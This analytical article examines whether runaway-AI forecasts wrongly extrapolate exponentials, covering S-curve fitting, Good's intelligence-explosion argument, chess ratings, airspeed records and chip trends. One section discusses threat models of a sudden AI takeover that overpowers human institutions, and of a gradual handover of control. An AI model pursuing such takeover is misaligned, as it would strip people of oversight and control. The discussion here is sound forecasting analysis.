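# Exponentialism: do runaway AI forecasts mistake S-curves for exponentials?

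## The charge and the curves it concerns

Exponentialism is the assumption that exponential growth will continue, made without asking what drives it or what could stop it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used the word in 2017 to describe an error he saw in predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). The boldest of those predictions concern an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that would begin once AI systems design better AI systems. Brooks and other critics argue that forecasters mistake the steep early part of an S-curve, which later levels off, for an exponential that will keep climbing. The dispute bears on whether AI systems will come to outperform people, and on how much time people would have to react if they did.

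### Brooks's iPod

Brooks had once made a forecast of this kind himself. In *The Other Exponentials*, a November 2004 column in MIT Technology Review, he observed that $400 had bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and one with 20 gigabytes by early 2004. If the yearly doubling continued, he wrote, people would be carrying 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) in their pockets 20 years later. He then predicted, without repeating that condition, that a teenager would "probably" walk down the street with every movie ever made on a $400 iPod.

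The arithmetic is correct, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million. But the highest-capacity iPhones and Samsung Galaxy phones on sale in 2024 held one terabyte, a twenty-thousandth of the forecast, and cost well over $400. Going from 20 gigabytes to one terabyte takes between five and six doublings, not the twenty Brooks had allowed for.

Another extrapolation in the same column erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Reading a DNA sequence cost $10 per base pair in 1990, and Brooks expected the price to fall to one cent by 2005. He calculated that if the exponential decline continued at that rate, sequencing a full human genome would cost $32,000 in 2020. The actual price by then was around $1,000 or less.

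Thirteen years after the column, Brooks (2017) wrote in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* that many people "are suffering from a severe case of 'exponentialism'". The magazine version, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, gives the iPod figures he used to show his laboratory's sponsors: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. The column had dated the 10-gigabyte model to 2003. Brooks extended the series to 2017 and got an iPod with 160,000 gigabytes, whereas the top iPhone that year had 256. He overstated the miss somewhat, because his figures show four doublings in five years and he extrapolated at one doubling a year. At the slower pace, the 2017 device would have held about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times the iPhone's capacity.

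Brooks's original blog post gives three ways an exponential can fail: it can hit a physical limit, demand can dry up so that nobody pays for the next doubling, or the process may never have been exponential. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was faltering in 2017 because the components had become so small, and held so few electrons, that quantum effects began to interfere. The iPod's storage stopped doubling for lack of demand, once it could hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos. One-terabyte phones later proved that physics had not been the obstacle. Brooks had remarked in the 2004 column that the iPod of that year already had room for the average listener's whole music collection, but he assumed that the collections would grow.

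Brooks doubted that AI progress was exponential at all. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced a sudden jump in performance, but he called that success "an isolated event" which had been 30 years in the making. He thought others might follow, but that no law determined how often. He still made this argument in TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI* (2024), repeating the iPod story to criticize people who extrapolate from the quality of ChatGPT 4 to versions 5, 6 and 7. Nine years of further gains make "isolated" a poor description of deep learning's success, but they do not show whether the gains are exponential or how long they will last.

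Brooks's own account of Moore's law also gives critics a reason for caution, because it shows that extending a short run of data, though risky, sometimes works. Gordon Moore had only four data points in 1965, and he extended them by ten years. The doubling went on for fifty years, though the doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two.

### Three growth curves

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant proportional rate, so that the doubling time stays the same. If A₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after a time t is

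A(t) = A₀ · 2^(t/T)

With a starting value of 1 and a doubling time of one year, this gives:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling K, and then levels off:

A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

Here T is the doubling time at the outset, while the value is still far below the ceiling. With the same start and a ceiling of 100:

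| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |

The proportional growth rate falls as the value climbs towards the ceiling. It drops to nine tenths of its original level when the value reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and to half when the value reaches half the ceiling. The curve stops steepening at that halfway mark, called the inflection point, which in the example comes at a value of 50, during the seventh year. The logistic values are 3 percent below the exponential ones after two years and 13 percent below after four. Noisy measurements can easily hide gaps of that size, so early data tend to fit both curves.

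Growth is super-exponential if the proportional rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, because its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, written t*:

A(t) = A₀ · t* / (t* − t)

With a starting value of 1 and t* at ten years:

| Year | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.375 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no finite value |

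Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbola grows slowly for most of the decade. In year 8 it stands at 5, when the exponential above has reached 256, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last four days. No physical quantity can become infinite, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to real growth has to expect the fit to fail before the date when the formula reaches infinity. The point that all growth has limits therefore applies more strongly to hyperbolic forecasts than to exponential ones.

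Anyone can check whether storage has doubled because it is measured in gigabytes, but AI capability has no such unit. Test scores and the length of tasks a system can complete both measure something about it, but progress that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another. For example, storage that doubles every year grows by one step a year on a scale that counts doublings. Claiming or denying that AI progress is exponential therefore means little without naming the scale.

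### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, made the case for an intelligence explosion in the same year as Moore's prediction, but his argument did not start from a curve. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same, until human intelligence lay far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

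Good also thought the step from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one would be short. The British scientist B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when people could more easily have children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but replied that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

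Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his premises. This step of his argument most needs scrutiny, because the premises yield a succession of better machines without fixing how much better each one is or how long it takes to design. If each generation brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, and progress would level off.

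Speed also turns the argument into a warning of sudden takeover, in which an AI system, or a group of them, gains the means to overpower human institutions before anyone can respond. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include speed in their definition of the explosion, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, worry that superintelligence could arrive before the measures to make it safe. If capability grew over decades instead, people would deal with many weaker systems first, see them fail, and have time to write rules and build defences. Brooks expects this slower course. He writes in the MIT Technology Review essay that less intelligent and less belligerent machines will come long before any malevolent superintelligence, and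 that some merely annoying ones will come before those. Slow growth would rule out a sudden takeover, though people might still hand over control bit by bit.

### Trend lines and feedback loops

The charge of exponentialism fits some of these forecasts much better than others, and it most clearly fits those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that "technological change is exponential" and his estimate that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. A forecast like this extrapolates a trend and fails if the trend doesn't continue, so the forecaster should have a reason to expect that it will.

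Good argued that if people build a machine of a certain kind, it will design better ones. He did not extrapolate from a trend, so his argument would be no less plausible had Moore's law ended in 1970. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise attributes the explosion to "cognitive reinvestment", in which intelligence is used to produce more intelligence. To refute this type of argument, a critic has to challenge the feedback loop, for instance by showing that improvements become harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. One can use growth equations to calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate, but the fate of the iPod is irrelevant to whether it is that strong.

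In practice the two kinds of reasoning mix. A feedback argument doesn't give a date, so people who want one usually take it from a trend. They project when AI will be able to do AI research and assume the feedback loop starts then. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good, then begins its own restatement with a trend, observing that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year. An error in the trend would shift the start of the explosion without affecting the claim about what happens afterwards. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This discredits his timing and leaves his conditional claim untested. That doesn't entirely help the claim's defenders, because a claim that no missed date can count against is hard to test.

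That last complaint is close to one that Brooks makes separately from exponentialism. He compares some arguments about future AI to arguments about magic: if nobody knows how a technology would work, nobody knows its limits, and no evidence can refute what people say about it. In an interview with Econlib (2018), he objected to opponents who always answer that the AI will be more powerful than he can imagine, and pointed out that everything people have developed has had limits. The host, Russ Roberts, sympathised but remarked that the opponents could still be right. Brooks's point counts against claims of unlimited power, but Good's argument requires only much more power than humans have.

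### What critics claim, and the basic reply

People mean different things by the charge. The most ambitious claim is that AI progress will level off before it matters, meaning before AI systems can do AI research by themselves or escape human control. This is also a forecast, and it needs some estimate of where the ceiling lies. In *The Myth Buster*, a Newsweek interview, Brooks says that exponentials "can't operate forever". That is true, but it is equally true whether the ceiling is just above today's systems or a million times higher.

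A more modest claim is that the data cannot show that the trend will continue. Berkeley Science Review's *Exponentials are scary* (2015) gives the example of an epidemic in Liberia, where new cases at one point seemed to be slowing, but it was unclear whether the epidemic was turning or the count had only been temporarily disrupted. This claim is far easier to defend, but it does less to support the critic's case, because the data cannot establish a nearby ceiling any more than they can rule one out. Someone who accepts it should be very uncertain about AI progress, and should therefore still consider an explosion possible.

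Other critics object that nothing known would keep the growth going. This is where Brooks is strongest. He explains that Moore's law could run for fifty years because a digital circuit only has to register whether a charge is present, so engineers could repeatedly halve the number of electrons without changing the answer. He knows of nothing comparable that would deliver AI advances on a schedule. This version of the objection is closest to the meaning of exponentialism, where the fault lies in never asking what sustains the growth. It also applies to the feedback arguments, but it cannot dismiss them out of hand, because AI that improves AI is a proposed cause. Researchers can look for evidence on whether that cause is strong enough. A forecaster may also point to more ordinary causes, such as rising spending on chips and research staff, but then has to say how long the spending can rise.

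In their basic reply to all of this, proponents of the explosion accept the S-curve but dispute its height. They conceded long ago that growth has limits. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom wrote that Moore's law must fail sooner or later, and cited the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. We can infer little from that limit about whether progress stops near the human level. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that humans may be the least intelligent species capable of developing technology. If so, there is no reason to expect a ceiling at our level.

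The logistic table above illustrates the reply. If its starting value of 1 stands for human ability, on some scale where the comparison makes sense, growth at that point is still at 99 percent of its original proportional rate, and an observer would see no sign of the ceiling. The curve keeps steepening until it reaches 50 times human ability, before the end of the seventh year. People would get little more warning from this S-curve than from an exponential.

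The table gets this result by assuming a ceiling of 100, which somebody would have to justify. With a ceiling of 2, the same formula gives an AI that never becomes more than twice as capable as a person. The few existing estimates of the real ceiling rest on weak evidence. Distance from the physical limits is not much of a guide either, because growth stops at whichever ceiling it reaches first. The iPod's storage, for example, reached the size of a music collection long before it reached any physical limit. If AI took a century to approach its ceiling, the result would not be a sudden takeover, even if that ceiling were far above human ability.

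## What early data can show about a ceiling

An observer who has seen only the early part of an S-curve knows very little about where it will level off. The formula for logistic growth shows why. If N is the current value, K the ceiling and r the growth rate while N is still tiny, then N grows at the proportional rate

r(1 − N/K)

A logistic curve's relative growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where N is the current size and K is the ceiling. While N is a small fraction of K, this rate is almost the same as an exponential's constant rate, r. Early measurements can therefore pin down r, but they barely depend on K. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because very different values of K would produce almost the same data.

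### Two ceilings, nearly the same data

Suppose an exponential and two logistic curves all start at 1 with the same r, and the logistic curves have ceilings of 100 and 10,000. The table compares the three curves when the exponential reaches 5, 20 and 50.

| Exponential | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Shortfall | 4% | 16% | 33% |
| Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | 5.00 | 19.96 | 49.76 |
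| Shortfall | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the matching exponential is always close to the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. If measurements may be off by 10 percent, they therefore cannot reveal a ceiling of 100 until the value is around 10, or a ceiling of 10,000 until it is around 1,000. Starting from 1, the second curve would double about ten times before the measurements showed any sign of a limit.

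Errors of 10 percent are common, and some are far larger. When Modis updated a curve of US AIDS cases after ten years, he found that some of his old figures had changed by up to 80 percent (*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, 2007).

Taking more measurements helps less than one might expect, because the forecaster has to estimate r from the same points. Fitting a slightly slower exponential removes most of the gap. While the original exponential climbs to 20, an exponential with a 6 percent longer doubling time can stay within 3 percent of the lower logistic. The forecaster therefore has to detect a discrepancy of 3 percent, rather than the 16 percent in the table. Stuart Armstrong, in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, similarly describes the task as telling apart two exponentials with nearly equal rates at the very beginning of their ranges.

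### How far fitted ceilings miss

To find out how large the resulting errors are, researchers generate noisy data from an S-curve whose ceiling they know, then check how well a fit recovers it. The largest such exercise comes from Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a study he carried out with Alain Debecker. It involved some 35,000 fits to simulated data, with varying amounts of noise and varying lengths of history. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20 percent in nine cases out of ten. (Modis's 2007 article puts the confidence at 95 percent and the number of fits at 40,000.)

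This is a respectable result, but halfway through the S-curve, growth has already reached the inflection point. On the curve with a ceiling of 100, a forecaster who waited that long would have only one doubling left to predict. The simulations also assumed that the underlying curve was logistic, which nobody can be sure of outside a simulation.

In April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, Constance Crozier demonstrated this more visually with an animation. She picked an S-curve at random, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the curve by least squares as more points arrived. The early forecasts were badly wrong. The estimated ceiling was still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had passed from exponential to nearly linear, and it became correct only once the data began to level off. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), a response to her animation by a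 data scientist who used to model drug effects, gives an even stricter rule from that field, that a fit is poor unless the data extend to at least 95 percent of the maximum effect.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, used much less information. They took five points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and added noise that typically exceeded the height of the curve at the first three points. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps, but caution that any single estimate is much less certain than the average of 500. The averages also look better than they are, because the researchers assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely,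 and so would have estimated exactly 1 with no data at all.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who by 2007 had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data, warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to his critics that this was within the expected error, which is fair, but it also shows that the expected error is wide.

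Sandberg and colleagues find that estimates of the ceiling made before the inflection point tend towards about twice the current level, which puts the inflection point close to the present. They cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. When they wrote, a little over a year later, the count was at least ten times as high. Part of the error came from later waves that the model did not include.

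Because of this bias, a critic of exponentialism who fits a logistic curve to AI data that are still rising steeply will tend to find that a slowdown is about to begin, whether or not it is.

### Ceilings that leave no early trace

The discussion so far has assumed logistic growth, in which the slowdown starts faintly at the outset and strengthens in a regular way. Three perfect measurements would then be enough to calculate the ceiling. Real growth may follow a different rule. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow at exactly the rate r until they reach half the ceiling, and only then slow. With these curves, even infinitely many perfect measurements below 100 would fit a ceiling of 200 and a ceiling of two million equally well.

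Growth can behave like this when one thing drives it early on and something unrelated stops it later. Armstrong gives the example of a new technology that spreads first among enthusiasts. If the general public decides in a different way whether to buy it, early sales don't indicate how many people will eventually buy it. Brooks's iPod is another example, since its storage figures gave no sign that demand was about to disappear.

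Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population where a tenth of the people belong to one group and nine tenths to another. In their first scenario, 30 percent of the small group and 80 percent of the large group are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after one day. In the second, 10 percent of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. These shares mean the disease can reach a quarter of the population in the first scenario and 99 percent in the second. The case counts nonetheless match for 18 days, so a forecaster working on day 17 would have had to make the same prediction for both.

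### What this means for forecasters and critics

A long run of steady doublings shows that growth was exponential over that period. It is not a good reason to be confident about the next five doublings, because an S-curve that is about to flatten would have produced the same run.

Critics who expect a plateau also struggle to say when it will come. Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, complains that people who know growth must eventually level off reason as if it had to start doing so at the moment of their analysis. Oil forecasts show how hard the timing is to predict, even though the Earth definitely holds a finite amount of oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues compiled the many predictions of an imminent peak that followed, and production rose past one after another. Not all of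 those forecasters fitted S-curves directly, but they all knew a ceiling existed and still could not say when output would reach it.

Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should offer a model of what will stop it or, without one, assume that the trend will last about as long again as it has so far. The demand for a model is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that AI will reach that level by a particular year. Ceilings of 100 and 10,000 fit the early data about equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

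Early data can rule out a low ceiling that growth approaches gradually. Suppose a quantity has grown to 50 and the measurements so far closely fit an exponential. If the growth were logistic with a ceiling of 100, even the best-fitting exponential would miss the data by 7 or 8 percent in places, too high at both ends and too low in the middle. Several measurements accurate to 2 or 3 percent would expose that pattern. A steady exponential trend therefore sets a lower limit on the ceiling, but only if the slowdown is gradual. It doesn't rule out an abrupt halt at 60, and it provides almost no evidence about whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million.

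### Knowing the mechanism

Forecasters do much better when they know what causes the growth and what will stop it. In an epidemic, new cases come from contact between infected people and people who can still catch the disease, so growth slows as the second group shrinks. The total can never exceed the population, however steep the early curve. One can be more precise with R₀, the number of people each infected person infects while nobody is immune. In a population of P people who mix at random, the outbreak starts to shrink once

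P(1 − 1/R₀)

people have caught the disease. With a population of one million and an R₀ of 3, that is about 667,000. The final total is higher, because people who are still infected go on infecting others, and in the simplest epidemic model it comes to about 940,000. With an R₀ of 2 it would be about 800,000. A forecaster who mistook 2 for 3 would therefore overestimate the total by less than a fifth, a better result than most curve fits deliver before the inflection point.

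The calculation has its own weaknesses. Sandberg and colleagues note that estimates of R₀ are most uncertain early in a new disease's spread, when people need them most. Populations don't mix at random, and people who hear an alarming forecast stay at home, which lowers the total number of infections. A forecaster can investigate each of these problems separately, by tracing contacts or looking at similar diseases, but can't find the ceiling by fitting a better curve to early case counts.

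Knowing the ceiling doesn't tell a forecaster when growth will slow. Armstrong draws several S-curves that have the same maximum but slow in different ways and reach their turning points at different times. He advises drawing the pure exponential first, then making an informed guess about how far the real curve will lag behind it. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from early COVID-19 research that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling. They would trust it only where the ceiling comes from independent evidence, since a forecaster who underestimates the ceiling will conclude too early that growth has passed a third of it.

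Modis wants anyone fitting an S-curve to first identify a mechanism, in which something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He accepts a good fit in place of a mechanism if the data already cover a large section of the curve.

AI forecasters know parts of the mechanism. As Alexander describes their position, they understand how data centres work and what they cost to build, but they are less sure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. They also have no settled explanation for scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers train them with more computing power and data, so they can't say at what point the improvement would stop. An epidemiologist can look up or estimate the size of the susceptible population, but the corresponding number for AI capability is disputed.

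### The choice of unit

The choice of measure also affects whether a curve looks exponential or S-shaped. Plus Magazine gives an example with two variants of COVID-19, each spreading exponentially at its own rate. Cases of the faster variant grow exponentially, but its share of all cases follows a logistic curve, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. The levelling off of that share is not evidence that the virus is spreading more slowly.

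The best-known case in AI is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a simpler measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Every fixed gain in Elo therefore multiplies those odds by a fixed factor, and on the usual scale 400 points multiply them by ten. Some writers have nonetheless taken the linear trend in Elo to mean that progress in chess is slower in kind than progress elsewhere.

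Imagine a program that gains 50 Elo points a year and starts 800 points behind an opponent who never improves. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

| Year | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead | −800 | −400 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| Odds of winning | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of winning | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Over the same 32 years, the program's Elo rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning follows a complete S-curve with an inflection point in year 16. All three descriptions are correct. The S-curve flattens after year 16 because the opponent has become too weak to measure the program's progress, which continues at the same rate in Elo points. AI benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 percent have the same limitation. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* correctly observes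 that an exponential must soon exceed the maximum score, but that maximum is set by the test.

Claims that progress is accelerating therefore depend on the unit, as do claims about inflection points, which a change of scale can move or remove. Other claims hold on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. In the example, the program draws level with its opponent in year 16 on any such scale, and if it stopped improving, every scale fine enough to register its progress would show a flat line. Questions about AI are better posed when their answers don't depend on the scale, such as whether a system will be able to do a particular job by a particular year.

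Claims about unlimited growth carry over between some measures but not others. Ord calls two measures similar if unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Elo points and odds are similar in this sense, so a ceiling on one means a ceiling on the other, and if one reached infinity at a finite date, so would the other. The chance of winning is not similar to either, because it stays below 100 percent however high they rise.

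Ord applies this to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. If the machine never fails, that average is infinite, but its reliability is only 100 percent. Likewise, an AI system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of task METR tests, but it could still lack abilities that those tests leave out, such as learning continually from experience.

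## Aircraft speed and computer hardware

Unlike early AI data, data on older technologies can cover a complete growth curve, so researchers can see where growth flattened and investigate why. Aircraft speed is a common example of a plateau. Computer hardware is the usual example of continued growth, although some of that growth stopped twenty years ago.

### Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976

The Wright brothers estimated that their aircraft reached an airspeed of 31 miles per hour on its first flight, in December 1903. The other speeds in this table are official records.

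| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer | Piston | 31 (estimate) |
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 127 |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 267 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 606 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,132 |
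| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 2,070 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet | 2,193 |

The airspeed record doubled about every three years between 1906 and 1913, then every thirteen or fourteen years until 1939. By then propellers were close to a physical limit. A propeller's tips spin as they move forward with the aircraft, so they reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does, and drag rises steeply. Piston aircraft have barely gotten faster since. A modified P-51 Mustang reached 532 mph in level flight in 2017, only 13 percent faster than the 1939 record.

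The turbojet, which drives an aircraft with a stream of hot exhaust instead of a propeller, restarted growth in the speed record. From 1945 to 1965 the record doubled about every 11 years, slightly faster than in the later piston era but far slower than in the first years of flight. It rose only 6 percent over the next 11 years.

Official speed records can lag behind what engineers are able to build. A German rocket aircraft flew at 624 mph in 1941, but the flight was secret, and no official record reached that speed until 1947. Aircraft also stopped getting faster about a decade before the official records did. The SR-71, which set the 1976 record, first flew in December 1964.

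### Why the SR-71's record has stood

The record turned fifty in July 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander says speeds plateaued because the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. This is broadly right, but he calls the engines ramjets, and the SR-71 had turbojets. A ramjet has no compressor and uses its forward speed to compress the incoming air. The SR-71's engines worked partly like ramjets at high speed, when some of the air skipped the later compressor stages and went straight to the afterburner.

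The physical limit on turbojets comes from heat. If air has an absolute temperature T and an engine meets it at Mach M, meaning M times the speed of sound, slowing the air down inside the engine heats it to about

T(1 + 0.2M²)

At the SR-71's altitude, the outside air is at about −56°C. As the aircraft slows this air down, the air heats to 117°C at Mach 2, a little over 400°C at the record speed of about Mach 3.3, and roughly 1,000°C at Mach 5. A turbojet then compresses the air, heating it further, before burning any fuel, so at some speed the metal parts can't withstand the heat.

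Other engines don't have this limit. In 1967 the X-15, a crewed rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 4,519 mph. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. Neither flight counts towards the record in the table, which is for crewed jets that take off under their own power. An aircraft going much faster than about 17,500 mph would leave the atmosphere for orbit unless something held it down, so aircraft speed has a natural ceiling of some kind, at about eight times the speed where the records stopped.

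Noise rules only partly explain why top aircraft speeds stopped rising. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, which helped confine Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, to routes over the sea. But airliners had never held the speed record, and the ban did not apply to air forces.

Air forces stopped asking for more speed because satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and missiles could deliver bombs faster than any aircraft. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, which were expensive to fly, and the US Air Force retired them for good in 1998. Newer fighters are often slower than older ones. The F-35, which first flew in 2006, has a top speed of Mach 1.6, whereas an F-104 set a record above Mach 2 in 1958.

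Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the last, which gave airlines a simpler reason to lose interest. On an eight-hour flight, the first doubling saves four hours, the second saves two, and the third saves one. The engineering also gets harder each time, so demand would probably have faded even without the ban.

An engineer in 1965 could have calculated roughly the top speed turbojets could reach. Alexander thinks a smart economist could also have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind of engine, but that would have required being right about satellites, missiles and airline economics. Informed people were still warning against underestimating progress. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, part of a study-group report at the National Academy of Sciences, observed that engineers' past forecasts of aircraft speed and similar trends had invariably proved too cautious.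 He complained that they imagined "a natural barrier ahead" which would flatten the curve. He was right about the earlier forecasts, but the official speed record rose only another 6 percent after he wrote.

### Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed

The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine had extrapolated the same history much more boldly in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He started with a person walking at 4 mph in 30,000 BC and added a horse at 30 mph, a train that reached 128 mph in 1905, aircraft and finally rockets. He saw that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but that a new kind always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Even on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, the curve bent upwards.

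Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that he was being too conservative. By 1982, the fastest any crew had traveled was about 24,800 mph, on Apollo 10's return from the Moon in 1969. Stine also extrapolated life expectancy and concluded that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

The curve had an impressive record when he wrote. According to Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it up in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped Earth's gravity in January 1959. Stine recounts this success after the event, so it is hard to know how many other forecasts he left out. Getting the date of orbit right also did not make the next forecast from the same curve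 more reliable.

Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds. He argued that a major scientific breakthrough must be on the way because the curve could not continue without one. This is an extreme form of Brooks's exponentialism, because Stine used the trend as evidence that the breakthrough needed to sustain it would come. *PREDICTION*, a 1996 post, credits the essay with many of the key ideas behind the technological singularity but calls the speed forecast "deeply flawed".

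Stine was right, however, that speed had grown through a succession of S-curves. His mistake was to assume that the rocket would also have a successor, and that it would arrive within twenty years.

### Four trends under one name

"Moore's law" often refers to several trends in computing: transistors per chip, clock speed, memory per dollar and computation per dollar. These rose together for decades but have since diverged.

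Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. If that trend had continued, a processor in 2025 would have run at about 5,000 gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors peak at around 6 gigahertz, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at just under 2. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, an article by Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, dates the break in the trend to 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book still showed clock speed rising exponentially until 2016, because it relied on a 2002 industry projection.

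Heat caused this plateau as well. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Each new generation shrank a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their previous values, which halved its area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could reduce the voltage in the same proportion. Capacitance also fell to 0.7, while frequency rose by a factor of 1/0.7, so the power per transistor changed by a factor of

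0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

Each transistor used half the power in half the area, so the clock could run faster without increasing the heat per square millimetre. But as transistors became very small, they began to leak current, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. With V fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed and put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead.

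The number of transistors per chip has kept growing, although each doubling has required more research effort than the last. Nvidia's V100 AI chip, from 2017, has 21 billion transistors, and its B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, a doubling about every two years. However, the B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, and the number of transistors per piece doubled every three years.

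Growth in memory per dollar has slowed much more. For two decades, makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, doubled the capacity of their chips every 18 months. According to a textbook by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, which Rieber cites, capacity then doubled every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. The cost of hard drives per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat until at least the time Rieber was writing, a few years later. From late 2025 into 2026, DRAM prices rose steeply as manufacturers moved production towards the memory that AI data centres need.

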